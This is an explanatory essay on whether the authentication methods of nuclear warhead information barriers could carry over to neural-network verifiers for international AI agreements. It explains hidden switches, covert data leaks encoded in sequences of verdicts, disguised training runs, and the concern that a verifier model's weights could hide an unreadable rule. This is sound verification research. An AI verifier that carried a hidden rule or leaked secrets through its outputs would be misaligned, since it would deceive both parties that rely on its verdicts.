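# Can a neural network verifier be authenticated like a nuclear information barrier?

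## What is an information barrier, and why must two rivals trust the same device?

An information barrier is a device, with agreed procedures for its use, that takes in secret data and releases only an agreed, non-secret result. Weapons laboratories, mainly in the United States, have worked on such devices since about 1990 so that a state could show that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead without revealing how the warhead is made. Some recent proposals for checking agreements about AI would have a neural network make the decision inside such a device. Whether the nuclear method can work for a neural network depends on what it requires of the device and the people who inspect it.

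### The inspection problem

*Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) describes how arms control between the United States and Russia has relied on counting warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would need a way to check individual warheads. Otherwise, a state could hand over a convincing dummy for dismantlement and keep the real weapon.

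Radiation offers such a check. Every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material, and some of the gamma rays and neutrons it emits pass through a closed container. A detector can count the gamma rays in each energy band. The resulting spectrum depends on which isotopes the object contains, their amounts, and their geometry (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). This makes the spectrum good evidence of a warhead but dangerous to share, because the amounts and arrangement of plutonium and highly enriched uranium are among the secrets that nuclear weapon states guard most closely. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) also raises the concern for national security, and adds that free access to warheads would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

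The host owns the secret object, and the inspector needs to know whether the host complies with the agreement. The two parties put a device between them that shows the inspector only a verdict, typically a green light for pass or a red light for fail. In *Information Barriers*, MacArthur (2000) describes the barrier as the hardware, software and procedures from detector to display. He pictured it as several moderately strong shells around the secret data, so that no single failure would let the data out.

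Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* retells a story from the physicist Alexander Glaser about Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s. Their hosts showed them a green light to confirm that some weapon components were real. One of the Russians remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

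The inspector's answer to this problem is authentication: the process of gaining confidence that the device works as agreed and that its verdict is true. The host has a matching process, certification, for gaining confidence that the device releases no secrets. (Usage varies. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies "authentication" to checks on data and has another term for checks on equipment, as Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, note.)

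The host demands total confidence in certification, while authentication is usually defined as giving the inspector only "appropriate" confidence. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) think two things offset the host's advantage: most such agreements are reciprocal, so the host of one visit is the inspector on the next, and either party can veto a design it does not trust.

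### A hidden switch and a hidden leak

A dishonest host would want a device that shows green for a dummy. The crude version always shows green, so an inspector can expose it by presenting an object that should fail. A better version works correctly until it receives a trigger, such as a radio signal or a prearranged set of circumstances, and then ignores the measurement. Arms control engineers call this a hidden switch. Testing will not find it, because nobody sends the trigger during the tests. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) observe in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that the inspector would have to compel the host to supply the signal. A host who has built a hidden switch is unlikely to comply.

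This is why authentication requires looking inside the device as well as trying it out. Geelhood and colleagues write that if the inspector cannot establish that the device is credible, it would be cheaper to skip it and take the host's word for what the containers hold.

A dishonest inspector, by contrast, wants a device that leaks secrets. A hidden transmitter could do this, but some leaks need no extra parts. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives the example of counting time. If a device finishes sooner when the radiation source is stronger, anyone with a watch learns something about the source. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) raises the possibility that the verdicts could also leak information. An inspector who had built the device could make it answer a different question from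 the agreed one and encode the answer in its sequence of passes and fails. Twenty containers give twenty pass-or-fail results, which is enough to transmit a number up to about a million.

### Why the remedies conflict

To guard against a hidden switch, the inspector wants to open the device and examine it as late as possible, because anyone who handles it afterwards could tamper with it. The host is worried about a leak and, for the same reason, wants to examine the device and then keep the inspector away from it. Each party will therefore insist on the last private inspection, as MacArthur and colleagues put it, but only one can have it.

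Measuring the warhead makes the device harder to inspect. Before the measurement, the device holds no secrets, and the inspector could take it apart without harming anyone. During the measurement, the warhead's spectrum enters the device's memory. The device may then contain the host's secrets, so the host cannot release it, even though it is the unit whose verdict the inspector most wants to check.

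Most projects have concluded that the host would in practice supply the equipment. Philippe and colleagues judge that this makes certification fairly easy but authentication extremely difficult, because the inspector has to examine a machine that the host built, on the host's premises and perhaps with the host's tools.

Random selection eases the conflict. In the procedure that MacArthur and colleagues propose, the two parties design the device together and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy for the measurement and at least one other to take home and dismantle. If the host rigs one of ten copies, there is a one in ten chance that the inspector will use it for the measurement. Rigging all ten guarantees that the inspector takes home a rigged copy, which exposes the host if the inspector can recognise the tampering. The method also depends on seals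 and surveillance to show that nobody touched the chosen copy before its use, and Tolk rules it out for any system that has already measured a sensitive item.

Philippe and colleagues also sketch a reversal of these roles, in which the inspector supplies a single-use barrier and the host keeps it forever. The host runs the measurement in the inspector's presence and commits to the result. It then tests the device as much as it likes, even to destruction, and releases the verdict once it is satisfied that the device did only what it was supposed to do. They suspect this arrangement deserves more attention than it gets, but say that certifying and authenticating a device simultaneously may be "an elusive goal".

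### Attributes and templates

The parties must also agree on what question the device answers. Designers have proposed two methods.

The attribute method tests whether some property of the object is above or below an agreed threshold. A height bar at a fairground ride similarly shows the attendant that a child is tall enough without revealing the child's height. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* lists the three attributes tested by one Russian design, built with American support. The object had to contain plutonium, the plutonium's mass had to exceed 2 kilograms, and its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, a sign of weapons-grade material. The barrier does not reveal the exact mass or ratio.

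The thresholds are the weakness, because both parties have to know them. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) argues that warhead designs differ so much that a range wide enough to admit every real weapon may also admit objects that are not weapons. Some of the most revealing properties cannot be used at all. For example, the dimensions of a plutonium component would help a great deal in spotting a fake, but a range narrow enough to be useful would itself be classified.

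The template method asks instead whether the object matches a trusted reference. A bank clerk who compares a signature with the specimen on file does the same, and needs no theory of what a genuine signature looks like. In the nuclear case the device records the spectrum of a warhead that both parties accept as real, then compares later items with it. Very little data will do. The Trusted Radiation Identification System, which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed, uses only 16 numbers, one for each energy band, as Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out. Kütt and Glaser, whose prototype runs on an Apple IIe home computer, use twelve bands and a standard statistical test:

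χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the twelve bands

Here Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays the detector counts in band i for the inspected item, and Tᵢ is the number for the reference. The sum is near zero when the two spectra agree and grows as they diverge. The item passes if the sum stays under a limit. The parties would have to negotiate a limit high enough that genuine warheads pass despite differences in age or manufacturing, but low enough that fakes fail.

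Because the inspector never sees the reference values, the match can be much tighter than any publicly agreed range. Yan and Glaser report a general view that this makes templates harder to cheat. But the template is secret, and someone has to protect it from theft and tampering between inspections. The method also fails if the reference warhead was a fake. The inspector can guard against this by choosing the reference at random from weapons deployed on missiles. Attribute systems need no stored reference, and the inspector can test them on unclassified material.

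### Design principles

Whichever method the parties choose, the decision requires only a few comparisons, which fit on a page. The US laboratories wanted the rest of the device to be as easy to follow. Tolk, presenting Sandia's approach in 2007, asked for systems that are simple, modular, inspectable and verifiable. Under this approach, all source code, including the firmware inside components, must be open to inspection, and designers must plan for authentication from the first concept.

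Geelhood and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, go further and hold that complete openness in hardware and software is the only way to achieve authentication. Their guidelines ask for

- source code with comments, along with the build instructions and a copy of the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run
- a minimal operating system, or none
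- no software that modifies itself
- no functions beyond those the measurement needs, with any unused hardware disabled.

Each extra function is one more thing to examine and one more place to hide a switch. Kouzes and colleagues accept that designers may have to give up performance to avoid extra functions, for instance by choosing an older processor over a newer, more powerful one with unneeded features. The reasoning is partly economic, since they expect the cost of authentication to rise faster than the confidence it provides, and they expect that confidence never to reach 100 percent.

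Host and inspector want nearly the same design, even though they fear different things. When MacArthur and colleagues listed principles for authentication and for certification, most entries appeared on both lists. Each party also objects to "black boxes" from the other side. The inspector's rule excludes any mechanical, electrical or procedural element that is "not fully transparent and understood by the inspecting party".

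### What a neural network is

All of these principles assume that a person wrote the rule that produces the verdict, so another person can read it. A neural network's rule comes from training instead.

A neural network turns some numbers into other numbers through many simple sums. Suppose a very small one took in the 16 band counts of a template system and had ten units in its first layer. Each unit has its own multiplier for each count. It multiplies the counts by these, then adds up the products and one further number. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. A final unit combines the ten outputs in a similar way into a single score, and the device shows green if the score is above zero. The multipliers and the added numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and this network has 181 of them. Large language models, the networks that take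 in and produce text, have a more elaborate layout and commonly a billion parameters or more.

Nobody picks these values by hand. The developers choose the layout, gather examples, and write a formula for the error, known as the loss, which is large when the network's output is far from the desired one. The parameters start out random. A training program runs some examples through the network, computes the loss, and works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower it. It then moves every parameter a small step in the helpful direction:

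new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where w is a parameter, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this a great many times, until the loss is low enough or stops falling.

People write the programs that train the network and run it afterward. An inspector could read all of both programs without finding the rule that separates a pass from a fail, because that rule exists only in the values of the parameters taken together. Training selects values that reduce the error on the training examples, whether or not a reader could make sense of them. Two runs from different random starting points will usually end with different parameters, even if the two networks agree on nearly every test.

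In the χ² test, T₇ is the number of gamma rays that the reference warhead produced in the seventh band. A single parameter of a large neural network rarely has such a clear meaning, because its effect depends on a great many others. The ban on black boxes requires elements to be both transparent and understood. The host can make a neural network transparent by disclosing every parameter, but neither party may understand what the parameters compute.

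## How did nuclear designers build a barrier that both sides could inspect, and did it work?

The rule inside a nuclear information barrier is short enough for both parties to read, so it should be an easy case for authentication. In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, set out to build a barrier that both could trust, and two years later they had working prototypes. In 2015 they still called the device a research tool and warned that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection.

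### One design, two prototypes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United Kingdom from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so the British engineers could not tell their partners what a warhead's spectrum looks like. The two teams had to design the whole device using only information that was safe to share, and Norway and the United Kingdom wrote in 2015 that they had done so throughout. Norway was therefore a realistic stand-in for an inspector who knows little about warheads but wants a full say in how the device works.

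The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads, built one prototype. Two Norwegian organisations, the Institute for Energy Technology and the Defence Research Establishment, built the other from the same design. In their 2010 report, Norway and the United Kingdom called the joint design essential because the device's only output is a coloured light. An inspector who sees only a green light can trust the result only if they know how the device produced it.

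When a gamma ray strikes a germanium crystal, the crystal produces an electrical pulse proportional to the energy it absorbs. An electronic unit records these energies, and its software checks whether they match the type of material the host declared. The unit shows green if it finds that material and red if the material is missing or there is too little of it. It then deletes all the data it collected. Germanium detectors are more demanding than the alternatives, but they can separate gamma rays with very similar energies, which the device must do to tell one plutonium isotope from another.

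The processor in the later, plutonium version was an ATmega 2560, according to Kütt and Glaser. It is a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, that hobbyists also use in home-made gadgets. It processes eight bits at a time, runs at 16 MHz, and needed no general-purpose operating system in this device. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, listed the design's aims, including the simplest possible solution, separate modules, and cheap parts that anyone could buy. Ordinary parts also help the inspector, who can buy the same model from a shop and compare it with the one in the device.

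### Which parts the inspector could check

Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module in the barrier for another, and could then check modules thoroughly for alterations. After the measurement, every module except the data-processing one could be available for further checks.

The 2010 report does not make clear whether the inspector would check the removed module or its replacement. If the inspector takes the removed module to a laboratory, the host cannot know in advance which module will be examined, so rigging any of them is risky. But the module used in the measurement goes unexamined. If the inspector checks the replacement, the evidence comes directly from the module used in the measurement, but the host has to accept a part that the inspector has just handled.

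The exception after use is more serious because it covers the data-processing module, which matters most. That module turns the spectrum into a verdict, so it is the natural place for a hidden switch. It has also held the host's secrets, and the host has reason to worry that deleting the data left traces. After seeing a green light, the inspector could examine all the other modules, but for this one would have to rely on earlier checks and on nobody having touched the device since. Modular design narrowed the conflict between authentication and certification to a single component but did not remove it.

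### The 2009 exercise

The partners first tried the device in the field in June 2009, swapping roles for a mock inspection in Norway. Norway played Torland, a nuclear state with ten "Odin" bombs, and the United Kingdom played inspectors from Luvania, whom Torland had invited to watch it dismantle one bomb. A cobalt-60 source replaced the plutonium, and the software in both prototypes checked for cobalt.

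Before the dismantling began, the inspectors had the rooms swept with ordinary radiation monitors to make sure that nothing radioactive was already there. Torland's staff then took the mock bomb apart in stages over several days, presenting the radioactive part to the inspectors in a different sealed container each time. At each stage, the information barrier checked the container that was supposed to hold the radioactive part, and ordinary detectors without a barrier then confirmed that the other containers held no radioactive material. Both checks were needed because a green light from the barrier could not rule out that the host was also smuggling some material out in a supposedly empty box. The barrier showed green all four times it was run.

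The inspectors reported a high degree of confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, even though nobody had authenticated the equipment. The host supplied everything used inside the dismantlement facility, and host staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The players pretended that both parties had checked and approved the equipment beforehand.

The inspectors mixed glitter into the adhesive on each container's seal, which made a random pattern that the host could not easily copy. They then took photographs of the seals back to their own room and compared them using their own software. They could do this because a photograph of glitter contains no secret information. A warhead's spectrum does contain secrets and can never leave the building, so the inspectors had to trust a machine on the host's side to check it.

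Relations between the teams grew friendlier during the work, and the inspectors described Torland's cooperation as exemplary. The partners later saw a danger in this, and in 2015 they cautioned that inspectors might confuse confidence, a judgement based on evidence, with trust, a belief about the other party's intentions. Some of the confidence in 2009 was probably trust. The exercise showed that a barrier can fit into the routine of an inspection, but no one had tried to get a rigged device past the inspectors.

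Even with better electronics, the barrier could not have proved that an object was a weapon. A green light meant that the container held the declared material, which is only consistent with a weapon. The partners called this the initialisation problem. They asked for documents on the bomb's history to compensate, but concluded that these would be of limited value unless measurements supported them.

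A second exercise, at a British site in December 2010, came closer to testing authentication, though with seals instead of a barrier. This time Norway supplied the inspectors. Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, describes how the inspectors picked two sets of seals at random from the host's supply. They took the first set away and destroyed it in analysis. The second set went into a clear plastic bag, which the host carried and the inspectors were to keep in view until the seals were on the container. MacArthur and colleagues describe the same random selection for whole devices.

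The selection went well, but both sides lost sight of the seals at points on the way to the container, and the inspectors had little confidence in what they had learned. The organisers had deliberately made the test hard by asking the host team to put security first and to be reactive. Even so, two cooperating governments could not keep a bag of seals in view, and a seal is much simpler than a computer. A plan that depends on watching one chosen barrier from selection to measurement therefore needs a good deal of practice first.

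### From cobalt to plutonium

After 2010 the engineers adapted the device to measure plutonium. The new version tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold, which would indicate weapons-grade material.

The designers also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code. A processor can carry out only its own binary instructions, so both versions have to be translated. Ada is a programming language in which the analysis looks fairly close to ordinary mathematics, so an inspector can read it with moderate effort. But the inspector has to trust the compiler, a large program that translates the Ada text into binary code and could add something that appears nowhere in the text. Assembly code names the processor's instructions one at a time. Its translation is close to mechanical, so an inspector could check it by hand, but the text is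 much longer and harder to follow. Dividing one fraction by another takes a single symbol in Ada but a long series of assembly instructions on an 8-bit chip.

Both versions performed the same mathematical analysis, and the partners wanted to know which was easier to authenticate. Their 2015 report explains the comparison but does not conclude that either was easier. It describes a general choice between a rule that people can read and a translation that they can check.

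In the autumn of 2012 the team took the device to Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of isotopic ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples. The partners used the results to work out how often the device might wrongly pass or fail an item in a laboratory. The 2015 report gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell from it how well the device worked.

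The designers considered it more important to settle what each light would count as evidence for. A laboratory team can count the mistakes because it knows what each sample contains. During an inspection, nobody on the inspector's side knows the true ratio, so a red light could mean a fake, a real warhead close to the threshold, or an ordinary measurement error. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how to interpret each light.

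Norwegian researchers later looked for weaknesses in the method itself. Each isotope produces peaks at particular energies in the spectrum, and the software fits a curve to the peaks to estimate how much of each isotope is present. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) re-analysed the project's data from plutonium samples. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in the curve fitting, and they judged that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied spoofing, in which a host places other radioactive sources near the item to disturb the result.

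In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit and colleagues then ran the method on data from used reactor fuel and compared the results with those from PC-FRAM, an established program for the same kind of analysis. The results mostly agreed. The differences came from other radioactive substances in the fuel and from the two programs using different parts of the spectrum.

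These researchers came largely from the institutes that had taken part in the project, so this was not an outside review. But they could do the work only because the partners had published the algorithm in detail. They also found a type of failure that reading the code for hidden switches would miss. The device could run exactly the agreed program and still give a wrong verdict, because the program handled some inputs badly. An inspector who authenticates a barrier therefore needs to know both that it runs the agreed program and that the program can withstand a host who chooses the inputs.

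### A barrier on a 1980s home computer

The British and Norwegian designers kept the device simple but used a modern chip, which is itself hard to inspect. Kütt and Glaser went further than the other projects by also choosing a simple processor. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, whose 1970s processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions.

They give two reasons to trust such an old chip. It has so little capacity that hiding a switch in the software would be extremely difficult, and its makers could not plausibly have planted a flaw in the 1970s to defeat a type of inspection device that nobody had yet specified. The 6502 is also unusually well understood. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip at high resolution and worked out its complete circuit, and another project used that circuit to build a working copy from separate transistors.

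The device uses a sodium-iodide detector, which is simpler but less precise than a germanium detector. Two extension cards connect it to the computer. The first supplies the detector with high voltage. The second holds the peak of each pulse long enough to convert it to a number from 0 to 255, which the processor reads. This takes about 50 microseconds per gamma ray. The program then adds one to the count for that number.

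Detectors drift, so the same gamma ray might register as 220 one day and 230 the next. To correct for this, Kütt and Glaser wrapped thorium-containing welding rods around the crystal. Thorium gives a strong peak at 2.614 million electronvolts. The program finds this peak and rescales the spectrum so that the peak falls at 226. The device ignores gamma rays below 150 thousand electronvolts, because a container can absorb them or a host can block them on purpose.

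Counting stops at 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate the designers expect one metre from a warhead. The program then merges the 256 channels into twelve energy bands and applies the χ² test to them. It needs about 4,000 bytes for code and less than 1,500 bytes of working memory. Since 6502 instructions are one to three bytes long, the code contains perhaps two thousand instructions, which a patient person could read in full.

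As an invented example of the test, suppose there are three bands instead of twelve. The reference item gives 1000, 400 and 100 counts, and the inspected item gives 1010, 390 and 160.

| Band | Reference (T) | Measured (M) | (M − T)² / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1010 | 100 / 1000 = 0.10 |
| 2 | 400 | 390 | 100 / 400 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 100 | 160 | 3600 / 100 = 36.00 |
| Sum | | | χ² = 36.35 |

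Nearly all of the sum comes from the third band, which is off by sixty counts, while the first two are each off by ten. Radioactive decay is random, so a band that should give 100 counts will usually give between about 90 and 110 (the typical scatter is the square root of the expected count). A surplus of sixty is six times the typical scatter (six squared is the 36 in the table), so the inspected item almost certainly differs from the reference.

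Whether the invented item passes depends on the limit. It would pass under Kütt and Glaser's limit of 100, which they describe as arbitrary. A loose limit may be reasonable, because random scatter adds about 1 per band on average. Even a perfect match in twelve bands would score around 12, and differences among genuine warheads would add to that.

The sum also depends on how long the device counts. With ten times as many counts in every band, the invented item would score 363.5 and fail. The parties therefore have to agree on the number of counts as well as the limit, and an inspector has to check both.

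Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the reference item. For the invalid item, they kept the same cobalt and added a weak caesium-137 source farther from the detector, which changed the spectrum only slightly. They measured each item 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups.

This is a good result for such a small computer, but the test conditions were easy. The template was an average of 150 measurements of the reference item, apparently the same measurements later used as the valid items. The sources were fixed in place in a laboratory, the test included no real variation between warheads, and no opponent was trying to build a fake that would score under 100. Even with no errors in 150 runs, the true error rate could still be about 2 percent.

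The larger claim, that simple old hardware is easier to authenticate, rests on argument because the measurements don't test it. Kütt and Glaser report no trial in which one team hid a switch in the machine and another team searched for it. The argument is strong for the processor but weaker for the parts around it. For example, the high-voltage supply is a ready-made module that they chose for safety, though they say separate, visible components could replace it. An inspector would also need to know that the chip in the socket is an old 6502 and not a newer chip in an old casing. They suggest using x-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age, but both were still plans in 2019.

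The prototype can also save spectra to a floppy disk, which Kütt and Glaser needed to collect their test data, but this function would have to be removed from a real barrier. They were exploring punched cards as a replacement for electronic storage of the program and the template, since anyone can see the holes in a card. But a card holding a secret template would itself be secret, and after a real inspection the host could refuse access to the computer's memory, as with the British and Norwegian data-processing module.

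Simple hardware also limits how complex the device's decisions can be. A 6502 can address 65,536 bytes of memory directly. A neural network with a billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill that memory more than 15,000 times. The method works because comparing twelve numbers with twelve others takes almost no computing, an advantage a verifier model would not have.

### Thirty years of prototypes

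The table is adapted from Kütt and Glaser's comparison of their device with its predecessors. Several rows include an FPGA, a chip whose internal circuits the user sets after manufacture, so looking at the chip does not reveal what it will do.

| System | Method | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (Brookhaven, from the late 1980s) | Attributes | Intel 186, FPGA | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
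| AMS/IB (United States, for work with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency) | Attributes | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, Windows |
| NG-AMS (its successor) | Attributes | x86 for data, 8051 for the barrier | 12 MHz for the barrier | Windows XP for data, custom for the barrier |
| TRIS (Sandia) | Template | 586 | Not given | ROM-DOS |
| NG-TRIS (its successor) | Template | AMD 586, FPGA | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
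| UK–Norway | Attributes | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX (Princeton, 2015) | Template | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II (the Apple IIe device) | Template | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

Most of these projects named simplicity as a goal, but Kütt and Glaser find that only a few achieved it. They include their own first attempt, IBX, among those that did not. It ran Linux on a ready-made electronics board, and although its software was open, the processor and board layout were proprietary.

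Much of the complexity came from testing more attributes. AMS/IB tested six. MacArthur et al. (2001) specified a neutron counter and a high-resolution gamma-ray detector for it, both of which can produce classified data. The finished system used four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. Each added attribute made a fake harder to build, but it also made the device harder to inspect.

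A simple barrier can depend on a complicated system, as in NG-AMS. Its barrier was an 8-bit microcontroller with custom software, about as simple as the British and Norwegian one, but the computer that supplied its measurements ran an embedded version of Windows XP and other commercial software. A host who wanted a false pass could tamper with the measurements before they reached the barrier. An inspector therefore has to authenticate everything that can affect the verdict, which in most of these systems included software that neither party had written.

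Rivals had also worked together on the design before. According to *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System*, a working group of the US energy and defence departments developed the approach behind one American demonstration together with representatives from Russian delegations. Joint design lets each party object early, but it doesn't establish that the machine actually used matches the drawings.

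Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. In their view, no system had ever both been acceptable to the host for measurements on classified items and given the inspector high confidence in the result, which might require access to the device afterwards. They were proposing a rival design, so they had some reason to stress the failings of the others. But the British and Norwegian partners had reached a similar view. At a workshop they held in 2011 with twelve other states without nuclear weapons and the United States, participants widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development.

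Politics may partly explain why no system has been accepted. Sandia developed an attribute system in 1999 for checks on warheads under START III, a treaty that the United States and Russia never concluded. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) shows the system being tested in 1999 at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. Without a treaty that requires such inspections, no government has to decide whether a barrier is good enough, and engineers can keep finding faults in prototypes indefinitely. The lack of an accepted system is therefore weaker evidence that the problem cannot be solved than it first appears.

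The nuclear information barrier is still a poor precedent for a neural verifier. Kütt and Glaser trace the failure to a lack of trust in the electronics that process the data. Both parties could read the decision rules, so those were not the obstacle. A verifier model would need much more powerful electronics than any system in the table, and it would add a decision rule that neither party could read.

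The finding that no system had been accepted dates from 2019, and later work suggests the problem remained open until at least 2024. Some designers have tried to divide the work between the two sides. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies its program. Others have turned to formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. A project summary from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (2024), describes a gap in checking that the code inside arms control devices does what it should, "no more and no less". In October 2024, the project was still looking for suitable tools for these programs, which are far smaller than a neural network.

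## Why put a large neural network inside an information barrier?

A nuclear information barrier can use a short decision rule because it is used to answer a narrow question. Verifying an agreement on AI would involve broader questions. Some could still be settled by comparing two numbers, but others would require reading secret text or code and judging its purpose. Neural networks are the only machines that do this with much success, so several proposals would put one inside the barrier.

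### What an agreement would need checked

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers rules for the largest AI projects, which use thousands of specialised chips for months. For example, states might agree to test new models for dangerous abilities, or to halt work on a model whose risks they cannot manage. The host would declare what it did with its chips. The inspector would need to know that the declaration is accurate and complete, and that the declared work follows the rules.

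Much of the research is about gathering accurate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Someone or something still has to use such records to judge whether the host complied.

The full evidence would include the host's training code, training data, model weights and users' conversations with the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model without paying to train it. The code contains the methods that keep a company ahead of its competitors, and the conversations contain whatever users have confided. Harack adds in *AI Verification* (2026) that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

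The inspector may also need to keep its tests secret. Harack points out that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A host who sees the questions in advance can also train the model to pass the test.

### Measurement and judgement

The table sorts some likely questions by what it takes to answer them.

| Question | Evidence | How to reach a verdict |
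|---|---|---|
| Did training stay under a limit on total computation? | Number of chips, speed, running time | Multiply and compare |
| Is the model in use the one that passed the safety test? | Model weights | Compute a hash and compare |
| Does the training data teach weapons design? | Documents | Read and judge |
| Is a declared simulation really a training run? | Code and data | Read and judge |
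| Are users getting help with cyberattacks? | Conversations | Read and judge |

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The host has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and has run them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The most they can have done is

10,000 × 8,640,000 × 10¹⁵ = 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations

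This is below the cap, so the barrier shows "compliant", whatever the chips were doing. An Apple IIe could do the sum.

The difficulty is getting accurate inputs. The inspector has to know how many chips there are, and a host near the cap will want credit for the time its chips stood idle. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also note that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ operations might therefore have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. The parties would have to settle these points, but both could read the rule that turns the numbers into a verdict.

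Suppose the host has exceeded the cap but says that half of its computation was weather simulation, which the agreement does not restrict. Baker and colleagues say that such a claim could look suspicious if a major AI company had spent $1 billion on the simulation. The barrier receives the simulation's code and data, and the verifier has to determine what the program does.

A fixed test that searches the code for the names of common training tools fails if the host renames them. A test that looks for a loop adjusting numbers in small steps to reduce an error, as training does, could also flag genuine forecasting software, which may use such a loop to fit its starting conditions to observations. The verifier therefore has to determine what the adjusted numbers represent. Suppose it finds 100 billion of them, none tied to a place or an altitude, and the "observations" are compressed text instead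 of temperatures. Together these facts suggest that a language model is being trained, so the verifier returns "not compliant".

None of those findings would be enough alone, since some real weather models are neural networks whose parameters have no clear physical meaning. An experienced engineer could follow the reasoning, but would struggle to write it as a fixed rule that also catches new disguises. A ban on training data that teaches weapons design poses the same problem. A list of forbidden words would flag a history of the Manhattan Project and miss laboratory notes that never mention a weapon.

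Some tests of a model's abilities take more judgement than others. Marking a multiple-choice test only requires counting the right answers. But Scher and Thiergart argue that an effective evaluation may require the examiner to try different prompts or retrain the model to see what it can do, and deciding what to try next takes judgement.

When a question does reduce to measurement, an ordinary program is the better choice. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a thousand small random networks of points joined by lines. Each point had one of three colours, and the model had to say whether any two joined points shared a colour. It was right only 35 percent of the time. A few lines of code can do this task perfectly, and the paper found that models succeeded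 more often at writing such code than at answering directly. Newer models would probably do better at answering directly, but rivals would still have more reason to trust a short program that both can read.

### Proposals for a verifier that releases only a verdict

Shumailov and colleagues propose something very close to an information barrier with a neural network inside. The parties agree on a model, its exact instructions, the inputs it may read and the outputs it may produce. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, and the business wants to protect its code. The model reads the code and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

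The model must also keep nothing from one case to the next. In a thought experiment, Shumailov and colleagues build the model into a chip, check the chip against its blueprints with radiography, and place it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Switching the power off would clear its memory. These measures resemble those for a nuclear barrier. They address whether the machine is the agreed one and whether it leaks, but they do not show that the model gives true answers. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model and found it capable and free of known hidden rules. Rivals would have to agree on how to vet it.

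They also accept that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, and that part of this weakness is unavoidable. A cryptographic proof needs an exact statement of what the machine should compute. No such statement exists for a question like "Does this endanger customers?", so nobody can fully prove that a model answers it correctly.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could jointly build an "Evaluations Bot" to test each other's models in a data centre that both trust. They expect the joint design process to assure both countries that the bot is competent and has no hidden rule for leaking secrets. This is optimistic, because two countries can agree on every step of a training process without knowing everything the resulting weights will do.

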